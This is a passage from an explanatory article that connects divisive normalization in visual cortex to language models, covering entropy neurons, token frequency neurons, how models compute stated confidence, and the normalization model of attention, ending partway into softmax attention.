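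The monkeys never reported their confidence, so Zylberberg and Shadlen compared the decoded signal with confidence reports from people in a similar task. Both were higher for correct choices and strong motion, and lower after slow decisions. In older recordings, the decoded signal was also higher when the monkey chose the target that was more often correct in that block of trials. But the signal might reflect how much the monkey expected a reward, which in this task depends on being correct. The experiment also doesn't show that the monkey used the signal.

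### Two predictions about certainty

If the brain uses probabilistic population codes, overall neural activity should grow with certainty. A researcher could look for the same pattern in a transformer by testing whether the length of a token's vector or the size of the logits grows with certainty. However, a layer that normalizes its input can't use that input's length.

The noisy divisor and the sampling account predict that responses to the same input vary less when the system is more certain. A transformer has no direct counterpart to this variability, because its forward pass, the computation from input text to logits, produces the same vectors for the same text every time, apart from small rounding differences. A chatbot's replies vary because a program draws each token at random from the final probabilities after the forward pass has finished.

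## How does normalization affect a language model's confidence?

A language model expresses its confidence about the next token in the probabilities it assigns to the candidates. It normalizes its final vector just before computing them, so multiplying that vector by ten would leave every probability the same. But extra length in directions that barely affect the last step lowers the model's confidence, and several models have neurons that lower confidence this way. When a user asks a model how confident it is in an answer, the stated figure comes from a different process, which starts well before the final normalization.

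### The last step before the probabilities

After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector $h$, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and applies softmax. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write this as

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix turns the vector's 768 numbers into 50,257 logits.

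Normalized vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. The matrix that turns them into logits stretches the sphere in some directions and squashes it in others, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far output probabilities from four open models lay from each model's ellipsoid. The outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude.

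The size of the logits therefore depends on the final vector's direction. The logits differ widely when most of the vector lies in directions that the matrix amplifies, and are nearly equal when most of it lies in directions that the matrix shrinks.

### Adding length that the matrix doesn't read

Suppose two tokens compete and their logits are 5 apart. Now add a component to the final vector, at right angles to everything already there, in a direction that $W_U$ multiplies by almost zero. The new component contributes nothing to either logit. But it lengthens the vector, so normalization shrinks everything else. If the component is $u$ times as long as the original vector, the gap becomes

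$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}$$

The table also gives the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Unread length added | Logit gap | Probability of top token | Loss if top token is correct | Loss if the other is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| Equal to the original | 3.5 | 0.972 | 0.029 | 3.56 |
| Twice the original | 2.2 | 0.903 | 0.102 | 2.34 |

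The same token stays on top throughout, but the model becomes less sure of it. A common measure of this is the entropy of the output,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. In the example it rises from 0.06 to 0.19 and then 0.46 bits.

The extra length's effect on the average loss depends on how often the top token is correct. If it is correct 90% of the time, adding twice the original length cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.33. If it is correct 99.9% of the time, the same addition raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.10.

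The added component changes the vector's length, but its effect comes from changing the direction, by 45 degrees in the second row and 63 degrees in the third. In models with LayerNorm, the learned offset $b$ adds a fixed set of logits after the division. These don't shrink with the other logits, so extra length can occasionally change which token is most likely.

### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in a feedforward layer has a fixed output vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. In 2023, Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed that some neurons in GPT-2 had unusually long output vectors that hardly affected the logits. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found them independently in 2024 and called them entropy neurons, because raising their activation changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activation did.

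Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They began with the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small, whose output goes straight to the final normalization. For each neuron, they multiplied the output vector by the unembedding matrix and measured how much the result varied across the vocabulary. Low variance means that the neuron raises or lowers all the logits about equally, which barely changes the softmax probabilities. They selected six neurons with low variance and long output vectors. Training penalizes large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they had no use.

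To see where the neurons write, the researchers broke the unembedding matrix down into 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a multiplier called a singular value. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions barely affect the matrix's output. The six neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. This near-null space is surprising because a matrix with 50,257 outputs could easily use all 768 inputs.

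Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, may be part of the reason. The team compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the difference was greatest for the ten or so smallest.

The main experiment tested whether the entropy neurons act through normalization. The researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated this with the divisor of the final LayerNorm frozen at its original value. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

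Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but how much the neurons relied on normalization varied. The change in the divisor accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The type of normalization doesn't explain the difference, since LLaMA2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm.

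Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found the same mechanism in Gemma 2 2B without starting from neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's vectors down into a large set of learned features. At layer 25, near the end of the model, only 0.4% of the features lay substantially within the ten directions that the unembedding matrix reads least, and most of these were active on a large share of tokens. The activity of one pair of features, which point in opposite directions, closely tracked the entropy of the output. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers froze the RMSNorm divisor. Other features in the same directions hardly affected entropy, so these directions probably have other uses too.

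### When do entropy neurons become active?

Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small at its average to see its effect. The loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but often rose on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. On one web page, for example, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", but the text continued differently, and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The last two columns of the table above show this trade-off. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

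The team studied repeated text in more detail, because a model can predict the second copy of a passage with high confidence. They took 100 tokens from a web page and repeated them. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both dropped, and the activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the team held the strongest neuron at its average activation from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. In natural text, where the repeated passages were only six tokens long, the same intervention reduced entropy by up to 20%.

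Another of the six fired strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat, when copying is riskiest. For example, after "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, the next "Mr." may well be followed by a different name.

Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict the token that followed it. When the researchers disabled the most important one, the strongest entropy neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over many repeated passages, the activation stayed at about 8. That average doesn't indicate which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

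Capping two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so not all entropy neurons make the model less confident. A neuron could increase confidence if its output cancelled part of what was already in the unread directions, because that would shorten the vector.

### Copying a false statement

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. The prompts state something false and then invite the model to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The model can copy "Japanese", answer "English" from its training, or say something else. Phi-1.5 answered "English", but switched to "Japanese" when its entropy neurons were fixed at their average activations.

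Such switches were rare. When Phi-1.5 had originally answered from its training, ablating 12 entropy neurons led it to copy the false statement in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% after ablating random neurons. When it had originally said something else, it switched to copying in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Ablating entropy neurons still changed more answers in total than about 99% of ablations of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, and just over 90% of those in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

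Scaling all the logits by the same factor can't change which token is most probable, and the researchers always took the most probable token as the answer. The switches must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits or from logits that the LayerNorm offset adds, which may be why switches were so rare. The experiment supports a link between entropy neurons and copying, but it provides little evidence about the neurons' effect through normalization, because that effect changes confidence and not the answer.

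The study also found that long output vectors are not a reliable sign of entropy neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write to the unread directions have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped length as a criterion. A neuron with a short output vector can still add a lot of length if its activation is high, but some neurons that meet the looser criteria may hardly affect entropy.

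Chatbots go through further training after they learn to predict text, and this changes how confident they are. Entropy neurons don't explain that change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this stage and found that largely the same neurons met the criteria for entropy neurons, with nearly the same weights.

### Token frequency neurons

As unread length grows, the logits move closer together, and without an offset all tokens would eventually become equally likely. When the context gives no information about the next token, a better prediction is each token's overall frequency in text, because "the" is far more common than "zebra".

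Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the output toward or away from these frequencies. They used Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. The model's output was closer to the overall frequencies when its entropy was high. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a direction in logit space. Moving the logits along this direction shifts probability from rare tokens to common ones.

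The team ablated each neuron in the last feedforward layer twice, once normally and once while holding the logits fixed along this direction. Holding them fixed removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss for some neurons, which the team named token frequency neurons. They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B as well.

When one of these neurons in Pythia-410M becomes more active, it brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies and so lowers the model's confidence. It does this by making common tokens less likely, because the model tends to predict them more often than their frequency justifies.

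Token frequency neurons change the logits directly, through the direction they write in, without relying on normalization. A model can therefore adjust its confidence with or without changing the divisor.

### Why more length can mean less certainty

In a probabilistic population code, more activity means more certainty. But an entropy neuron that adds length that doesn't directly affect the logits makes the model less certain. The total length of the final vector is therefore a poor guide to certainty, since it may have grown because the evidence for one token is strong or because an entropy neuron is active. The logits match the population code better, because larger differences between them do mean more certainty, although the model computes them only after normalization.

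Entropy neurons are more like cross-orientation suppression in visual cortex than like Hénaff and colleagues' noisy-divisor account, in which a larger divisor goes with more certainty. Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence by enlarging the divisor but contribute almost nothing to the logits directly, much as a grating can suppress a neuron without driving it.

The length of a token's vector could also be related to confidence earlier in the network. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which this length represents confidence, because later updates turn a longer vector less. This is compatible with entropy neurons, which act through the final normalization, when no more updates follow. The theoretical model is an interpretation of length and doesn't measure how length relates to a language model's accuracy or stated confidence.

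### Output entropy and stated confidence

Liang and colleagues distinguish entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, from confidence that an answer is correct. When they asked a small model for an opinion, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but its answers all took the same side. When they asked it a maths question, its sampled answers agreed with each other but were wrong.

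Stated confidence is what a model reports when asked how sure it is. Suppose it must choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Extra unread length would make the ten probabilities more equal, and so make its choice of rating less certain. But if "Almost certain" was the most probable rating, it would normally remain so. Lowering the rating itself requires changing the ratings' logits relative to each other.

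Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, produces a confidence rating. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, the rating instructions and "Confidence:". The model might compute its confidence only at the final colon, when it has to report it, or it might compute it as soon as it has processed the answer and retrieve it later.

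The line break is a good place to tell these possibilities apart because the vector there can't depend on the later request for a rating. In this kind of transformer, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. If changing that vector shifts the rating, the model must already have represented something about its confidence at the line break.

#### Steering, patching and swapping

To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the residual stream over 25 questions with the highest ratings and subtracted the average over 25 with the lowest. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector didn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the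 line break had no effect.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's token vectors with averages from other questions, which reduced the model's stated confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original vector only at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, and recovered the most at layer 25. Restoring the vector at the token after the line break brought back almost none.

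These results could also mean that the line break stores the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. To test this, the team swapped line-break vectors between questions. The stated confidence fell when a question with a high rating received the vector from one with a low rating, and rose in the reverse swap. These shifts were larger than those from control swaps between questions with similar ratings, which measured the disruption caused by inserting any foreign vector.

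Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. The effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. But preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, mostly in layers 22 to 28. The information therefore moves from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

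With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no clear effect. The information may have travelled through the more than one hundred tokens between them. The line break also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, however, ablating only the line break had no effect, perhaps because the model's written reasoning also carried the information.

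#### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence. The vector at the line break explained a further 38%, which suggests that the model bases its rating on more than how probable the tokens were.

The researchers also steered, patched and ablated activations at the token just before the answer, whose final vector determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these interventions changed the stated confidence. They compare this to theories in neuroscience in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of a decision rather than from the signal that produced it.

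Stated confidence is not necessarily more accurate than token probability, even when it comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 71% of the time, while the average token probability was higher 75% of the time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a wider gap in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, where output entropy separates correct from incorrect answers much better than stated confidence, which can be close to chance.

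Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted its stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04, but this somewhat overstates the separation. When the researchers computed the directions by subtracting average vectors, the cosine reached 0.26. It fell to −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply.

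On maths problems, steering along the stated-confidence direction moved Mistral's average stated confidence from 23% at the strongest negative setting to 99% at the strongest positive one.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied the final position, where the model produces its rating. In two models with 3 billion parameters, they found a small set of feedforward layers and attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raise the rating for wrong answers. They measured this effect by subtracting the average logit of low ratings from the average logit of high ones. Subtraction cancels anything that adds equally to all the logits, but not a change in their scale. If the activation vector had extra length in directions the output layer doesn't read, normalization could therefore shrink the difference without changing the rating.

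Scale can't be the whole explanation, because the interventions also changed the ratings. Replacing the outputs of ten components with averages cut Llama's calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.57 to 0.02 on one set of questions. But a low calibration error doesn't mean that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model that gave every answer the same rating, equal to its overall accuracy, would have no calibration error.

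### Is stated confidence in the length or the direction?

None of these experiments separates length from direction. Kumaran and colleagues trained their probes on vectors that still varied in length, and their swaps replaced length and direction together. Their steering also changed both. At the stronger of the two main settings, steering toward high confidence made the line-break vector 9% shorter, and steering toward low confidence made it 10% longer. Since the steering vector is the difference between the high-confidence and low-confidence averages, vectors at the line break were apparently shorter when the model was more confident. A probe might therefore be able to predict stated confidence from length alone.

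There is some evidence that length doesn't matter. At the token after the line break, steering changed the length by similar amounts, though with opposite signs, and the rating did not move. The final colon also receives the information through attention, which normalizes its input, so whatever form the information has at layer 25, it must be in the vector's direction by the time attention transfers it.

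If so, the differences in direction are small. The line-break vectors for different questions mostly had cosines above 0.998 with each other, so they pointed within about four degrees of one another. Most of each vector is therefore the same for every question, and this shared part could act as a reference component.

Aparin and Gaintseva did not test stated confidence, but their three probes would show where the information is. A researcher could find out what the model uses by repeating the swaps with length and direction separated. In the first test, the vector for a question with a high rating would take the direction of a low-confidence vector but keep its own length. In the second, it would keep its own direction and take only the low-confidence vector's length. If the model uses direction, the first swap should lower the rating about as much as a full swap, and the second should barely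 change it.

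## How does attention act through normalization in the brain?

People and monkeys can attend to one thing while looking at another. In a typical experiment, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a cue tells it which of two gratings to monitor. One grating lies in a neuron's receptive field and the other on the opposite side of the screen. The image is the same whichever grating the monkey attends to, so any difference in the neuron's response must come from attention.

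Neurons in visual cortex usually respond more when a monkey attends to the grating in their receptive field, but experiments disagreed about how the increase depends on contrast. In 2000, Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone reported that attention raised the responses of V4 neurons by a large percentage at low and intermediate contrasts but only modestly at high contrast, as if the grating had more contrast. This is a change in contrast gain, which lowers the semi-saturation constant and leaves the neuron's maximum response unchanged. Other results pointed to a change in response gain, which multiplies the response by the same factor at every contrast. In 2006, Williford and Maunsell found an effect between these two in V4, with an increase of about 80% at low contrast and 20% at high contrast.

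### Multiply first, then divide

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, proposed that a single computation produces all of these results. Attention multiplies the drive to each neuron, and the usual division follows:

$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{A_i D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j w_{ij} A_j D_j}$$

The factors $A_i$ make up the attention field. They are above 1 for neurons that represent the attended place or feature, and 1 for all others. The weights $w_{ij}$ describe the normalization pool, which covers a larger area and a wider range of orientations than the neuron's own receptive field. (The exponent is 1 here for simplicity.)

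Because attention enters both the numerator and the divisor, its effect depends on how much of the pool it reaches. Suppose the grating is small and the attention field is wide enough to cover all of it. Attention then multiplies every drive by the same factor $g$. If the drives are proportional to the contrast $c$, the response becomes

$$R = \gamma\,\frac{g\,c}{\sigma + g\,c} = \gamma\,\frac{c}{\sigma/g + c}$$

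This is a pure change in contrast gain. With $g = 2$, attention has exactly the same effect as doubling the contrast.

Now suppose the grating is large and the attention field covers only the part in the neuron's receptive field. Attention still doubles the numerator, but much of the pool's activity comes from parts of the grating outside the attention field. If the attended part supplies a fifth of that activity, the response is

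$$R = \gamma\,\frac{2c}{\sigma + 0.2 \times 2c + 0.8c} = \gamma\,\frac{2c}{\sigma + 1.2c}$$

The table uses a semi-saturation constant of 10% contrast and a ceiling of 50 spikes per second without attention. For simplicity, both cases start from the same unattended responses.

| Contrast | Unattended | Attended, wide field | Attended, narrow field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 25 (+50%) | 31 (+88%) |
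| 10% | 25 | 33 (+33%) | 45 (+82%) |
| 40% | 40 | 44 (+11%) | 69 (+72%) |
| 80% | 44 | 47 (+6%) | 75 (+70%) |

With the wide attention field, the benefit almost vanishes at high contrast because the divisor has nearly doubled too. With the narrow field, the benefit stays between 70% and 88%, which is close to a pure change in response gain. A field that covers most but not all of the pool gives intermediate results.

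In their simulations, Reynolds and Heeger switched between the two patterns by changing only the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field. They suggest that differences in these sizes explain why the monkey experiments disagreed. The gratings in the 2000 experiment were small compared with the neurons' receptive fields, while Williford and Maunsell's filled them. Williford and Maunsell's monkeys also had to move their eyes accurately to the target, which may have narrowed their attention, whereas the monkeys in the 2000 experiment only had to release a lever. Neither experiment measured the attention field, so this part of the explanation was a guess.

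### Attention to one of two stimuli

The order of the two steps matters most when two stimuli compete. Suppose a neuron's receptive field contains two patterns at 40% contrast, and only one drives the neuron. With the constants from the table and a pool that weights both patterns equally, the neuron fires 40 spikes per second for its preferred pattern alone and 22 for the pair. If attention doubles the drive from the preferred pattern, the response to the pair rises to 31. If it doubles the drive from the other pattern, the response falls to 15, because only the divisor grows. Attention can therefore reduce a neuron's response even though no factor in the attention field is below 1.

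Recordings from several visual areas show both changes. When a monkey attends to one of two stimuli in a neuron's receptive field, the neuron's response moves toward its response to that stimulus alone. Robert Desimone and John Duncan explained this in 1995 with biased competition, in which neurons that represent different stimuli compete and attention favours those that represent the attended stimulus. Stefan Treue and Julio Martinez-Trujillo instead proposed feature-similarity gain, in which attention multiplies a neuron's response by a factor that depends on how well the neuron's preferences match the attended feature or place.

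Reynolds and Heeger's model combines the two ideas. The attention field supplies the match between neuron and target, and the divisor supplies the competition. The model differs from feature-similarity gain mainly in that attention multiplies before the division. If attention multiplied responses after the division, it would change response gain whatever the size of the stimulus, and it would need factors below 1 to suppress anything.

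Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, proposed a competing normalization model in which attention works only by adjusting normalization. Their model also explains why attention has a stronger effect when a receptive field contains several stimuli. But it predicts that attention always changes response gain, so an experiment that produces both kinds of gain change could distinguish the two models.

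### Changing the size of the attention field

Herrmann, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2010), in *When size matters*, ran such an experiment on people. Two gratings appeared briefly, one on each side of a central point, and a cue then indicated which one participants should judge as tilted left or right. An earlier cue had drawn their attention to that grating's side (a valid cue), to the other side (an invalid cue) or to neither. In one version, a flash near one grating attracted attention involuntarily. In the other, participants directed their attention voluntarily, following a cue at the centre.

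To widen the attention field, the researchers used small gratings that could appear at any of five places on each side. To narrow it, they used large gratings in fixed places and, in the voluntary version, surrounded them with distracting patterns. Brain imaging confirmed that attention spread over a larger part of V1 when the grating's location was uncertain.

The table gives two numbers from the curves fitted to performance. Attention should lower the half-maximum contrast if it changes contrast gain, and raise the top score, a measure of accuracy at high contrast, if it changes response gain.

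| Attention and stimulus | Half-maximum contrast, valid / invalid cue | Top score, valid / invalid cue |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary, small and uncertain | 22.5% / 32.1% | 2.69 / 2.46 |
| Involuntary, large and fixed | 17.4% / 17.7% | 2.64 / 1.41 |
| Voluntary, small and uncertain | 30.9% / 41.0% | 2.99 / 2.68 |
| Voluntary, large and fixed | 30.5% / 29.5% | 2.81 / 2.06 |

Both kinds of attention followed the predicted pattern. With small, uncertain gratings, a valid cue lowered the half-maximum contrast without a statistically significant change in the top score. With large, fixed gratings, the cue raised the top score and left the half-maximum contrast nearly unchanged.

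The evidence is stronger for involuntary attention, where the data ruled out both a model with only contrast gain and one with only response gain. For voluntary attention, the data did not rule out response gain alone. Each experiment had only four participants, though each completed thousands of trials. The researchers changed the size of the grating and the spread of attention together, so the results don't separate their effects. They measured accuracy, which reflects the responses of neurons only under certain assumptions about neural noise.

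*Effects of visual short-term memory load and attentional demand* later reported the same link in people, with contrast gain when attention was spread widely and response gain when a cue let participants narrow it.

### Does attention help most where normalization is strongest?

If attention works by shifting the balance between a neuron's drive and its divisor, it should have a larger effect where the divisor suppresses the response more. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* tested this in six people per experiment using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

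The researchers overlaid two striped noise patterns, oriented either the same way or at right angles. Both combinations produced less activity than the sum of the responses to each pattern alone, and matching orientations produced the least. The researchers used the difference between the two combinations to measure how strongly each voxel normalized similar features. They then compared this measure with how much the voxel's activity rose when people attended to a single pattern. Voxels with stronger normalization also showed larger effects of attention, most clearly in V1 and in V3, a later visual area.

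A voxel with a strong signal might show large differences on both measures even if the measures were not otherwise related. The team therefore grouped the voxels by how reliably they responded to visual patterns. In V1, the relationship held within each group, but in V3 it seemed to depend on the more responsive voxels.

Another experiment changed the strength of normalization directly. People attended to the left or right of a screen while both sides showed overlaid patterns. Attention raised activity more when the overlaid patterns had matching orientations, which made them normalize each other more strongly. The original model does not readily explain this, because its normalization pool covers nearly all orientations. The researchers suggest a pool tuned to orientation instead, like the one in macaque V1.

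### Attention to a house or a body

*The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* tests the model on objects. Nineteen people viewed semi-transparent pictures of houses and human bodies, alone or overlaid, and attended to the houses, the bodies or a coloured dot at the centre. Overlaying the pictures kept people from selecting one by its location.

The researchers compared three models of the response to a pair. For a voxel that responds more to bodies, with attention on the body, the weighted average and the normalization model are

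$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{\beta R_{\text{body}} + R_{\text{house}}}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\beta L_{\text{body}} + L_{\text{house}}}{\beta + 1 + \sigma}$$

The factor $\beta$ is the effect of attention, the $R$ terms are the responses to each picture alone, and the $L$ terms are the drives. In the averaging model, attention strengthens the body's contribution but leaves the divisor at 2. In the normalization model, it also enlarges the divisor, which weakens the house's contribution. The third model adds the two contributions.

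The normalization model predicted the responses best in all five brain regions tested. When nobody attended to the pictures, the weighted-average model did nearly as well in some regions, so attention accounted for much of the normalization model's advantage. For example, attending to a voxel's preferred picture almost eliminated the other picture's influence, but the preferred picture kept much of its influence when people attended to the other one. The normalization model came closest to predicting this asymmetry in every region except one that specializes in scenes. In V1, shifting attention between the pictures had no significant effect, and the simpler models predicted that result better.

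All the pictures had the same contrast, so the experiment could not distinguish contrast gain from response gain. Imaging may reflect signals arriving from other areas as well as the firing of local neurons. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* reports that normalization affects various measures of brain activity differently, so studies could find different kinds of gain change partly because they measured different signals.

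### Can the model fit any result?

The model can produce contrast gain, response gain or any mixture of the two, so it might seem impossible to refute. This is a fair criticism of the original simulations, because Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field to resemble known results, and added some baseline activity to improve the resemblance. They did not formally fit the data.

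The experiment by Herrmann and colleagues answers part of the criticism because they manipulated the attention field and confirmed its size with a separate measurement. The study of houses and bodies addressed the problem of extra parameters by fitting each model to half of the data and testing it on the other half, where unnecessary parameters would not help. The researchers also simulated groups of neurons that added, averaged or normalized their inputs, and the normalization model performed best only for the neurons that normalized.

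The model has also failed a test of its prediction that attention to a feature, such as a direction of motion, should mainly change response gain. *Temporal attention affects contrast response function by response gain* describes an earlier study that found this effect whether people attended to a narrow or a wide range of features. But Schwedhelm, Krishna and Treue (2016) obtained a different result in *An Extended Normalization Model of Attention Accounts for Feature-Based Attentional Enhancement*. They showed six people two overlaid patterns moving in different directions and cued them to attend to a narrow or wide range of directions. They varied the motion's coherence (how consistently each pattern moved) instead of contrast.

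A wide range produced mainly response gain, while a narrow range also lowered the coherence people needed, which is equivalent to contrast gain. In the original model, any drop in the coherence needed should have been larger for the wide range. Schwedhelm and colleagues could explain their results by giving similar directions more weight in the pool, or by letting attention add to the divisor independently of the stimulus. The imaging study of overlaid stripes also supports a tuned pool, but each extension makes the model more flexible.

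The model also describes only steady responses. In the 2000 experiment, attention had no effect on the first burst of firing after a high-contrast grating appeared. Division through feedback, as in Heeger's 1993 model, might explain why attention's effect was delayed.

### Salience from the stimulus itself

Some things attract attention without any cue or goal. A vertical bar among horizontal bars stands out immediately, though it is no brighter or larger than the others.

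A tuned normalization pool can produce this effect. Suppose a bar of 40% contrast has eight neighbours, and each neighbour adds 20% of its drive to the divisor if its orientation matches and 5% if it doesn't. With the constants used above, a horizontal bar surrounded by horizontal bars produces a response of $50 \times 40/(10+40+64) = 18$ spikes per second. A vertical bar there produces $50 \times 40/(10+40+16) = 30$. All the bars have the same contrast, but the neighbours add only a quarter as much to the divisor when the central bar is vertical. If the pool gave every orientation equal weight, the two responses would be the same.

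In the late 1990s, Zhaoping Li proposed that V1 uses such differences to guide the eyes. Under this hypothesis, V1 holds a salience map, where the salience of each place is the response of the most active neuron there, whatever feature that neuron prefers. The superior colliculus then directs the gaze to the most salient place.

The border between a region of left-tilted bars and a region of right-tilted bars is easy to see, because bars at the border have fewer similar neighbours. The border becomes much harder to find when a pattern of horizontal and vertical bars covers the whole image. Li's hypothesis explains this effect because its map uses only the strongest response at each location. Away from the border, the added bars evoke stronger responses than the tilted ones, so the border no longer stands out on the map.

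The most distinctive evidence depends on which eye receives the image. V1 is the only visual area of the cortex whose neurons distinguish left-eye signals from right-eye signals. In one experiment, people searched for an O among Xs. One X appeared only to the right eye, and everything else appeared only to the left. That X looked like the others, yet people's eyes often went to it before they found the O. Li had predicted this result, and salience maps in higher areas would not easily explain it. Other experiments have produced some conflicting data. The hypothesis requires only that suppression be stronger between similar neighbours, so evidence for it does not show that the suppression is divisive.

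### Where to look for salience

In Li's hypothesis, salience results from competition within V1. In the normalization model, attention changes the competition by changing its inputs. This model predicts that any system in which items compete through division should make an item more salient by enlarging that item's input before the division.

The effect on the other items can show whether attention acts before or after the division. In the earlier example with two patterns, suppose each pattern is preferred by a different neuron and both neurons fire 22 spikes per second. Doubling one drive before the division changes the responses to 31 and 15, whereas doubling one response after the division would raise it to 44 and leave the other at 22. Multiplying every input by the same factor should also make no item more salient than another. In a transformer, where softmax makes tokens compete, the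 prediction is that a token's salience lies in the size of its term before softmax divides by the total.

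## How do language models encode which tokens matter?

Softmax, which sets how much each token contributes to an attention layer's output, is also a form of normalization. It divides each token's exponentiated score, $e^{c_i}$, by the sum of these terms over all the tokens the current token can attend to. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) compares softmax to Heeger's equation. In softmax, the exponential replaces the power, and the sum over tokens replaces the normalization pool.

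In the normalization model of attention, an attention factor multiplies a neuron's drive before the division. Raising a token's score has the same effect, because adding 0.69 to a score doubles its exponential. Four tokens with equal scores each get 25% of the weight. Doubling one token's exponential raises its share to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, although their scores haven't changed.

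According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), physiological evidence directly supports powers like the one in Heeger's equation, while exponentials like softmax's appear mainly in statistical fits to spike data. But the two are closely related. If a neuron's drive is $D_i = e^{c_i}$, then $D_i^{\,n} = e^{n c_i}$, so Heeger's equation with an exponent of $n$ becomes softmax with every score multiplied by $n$, except for the semi-saturation constant.

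The larger difference is that softmax has no constant in its divisor, so it must distribute all of the weight even when no token is relevant. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a forced choice. If there are three tokens and all their scores drop from 0 to −5, they still share 100% of the weight. With a constant of 1 in the divisor, their combined weight would fall from 75% to 2%.

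### Query length, key length and angle

A token's score depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

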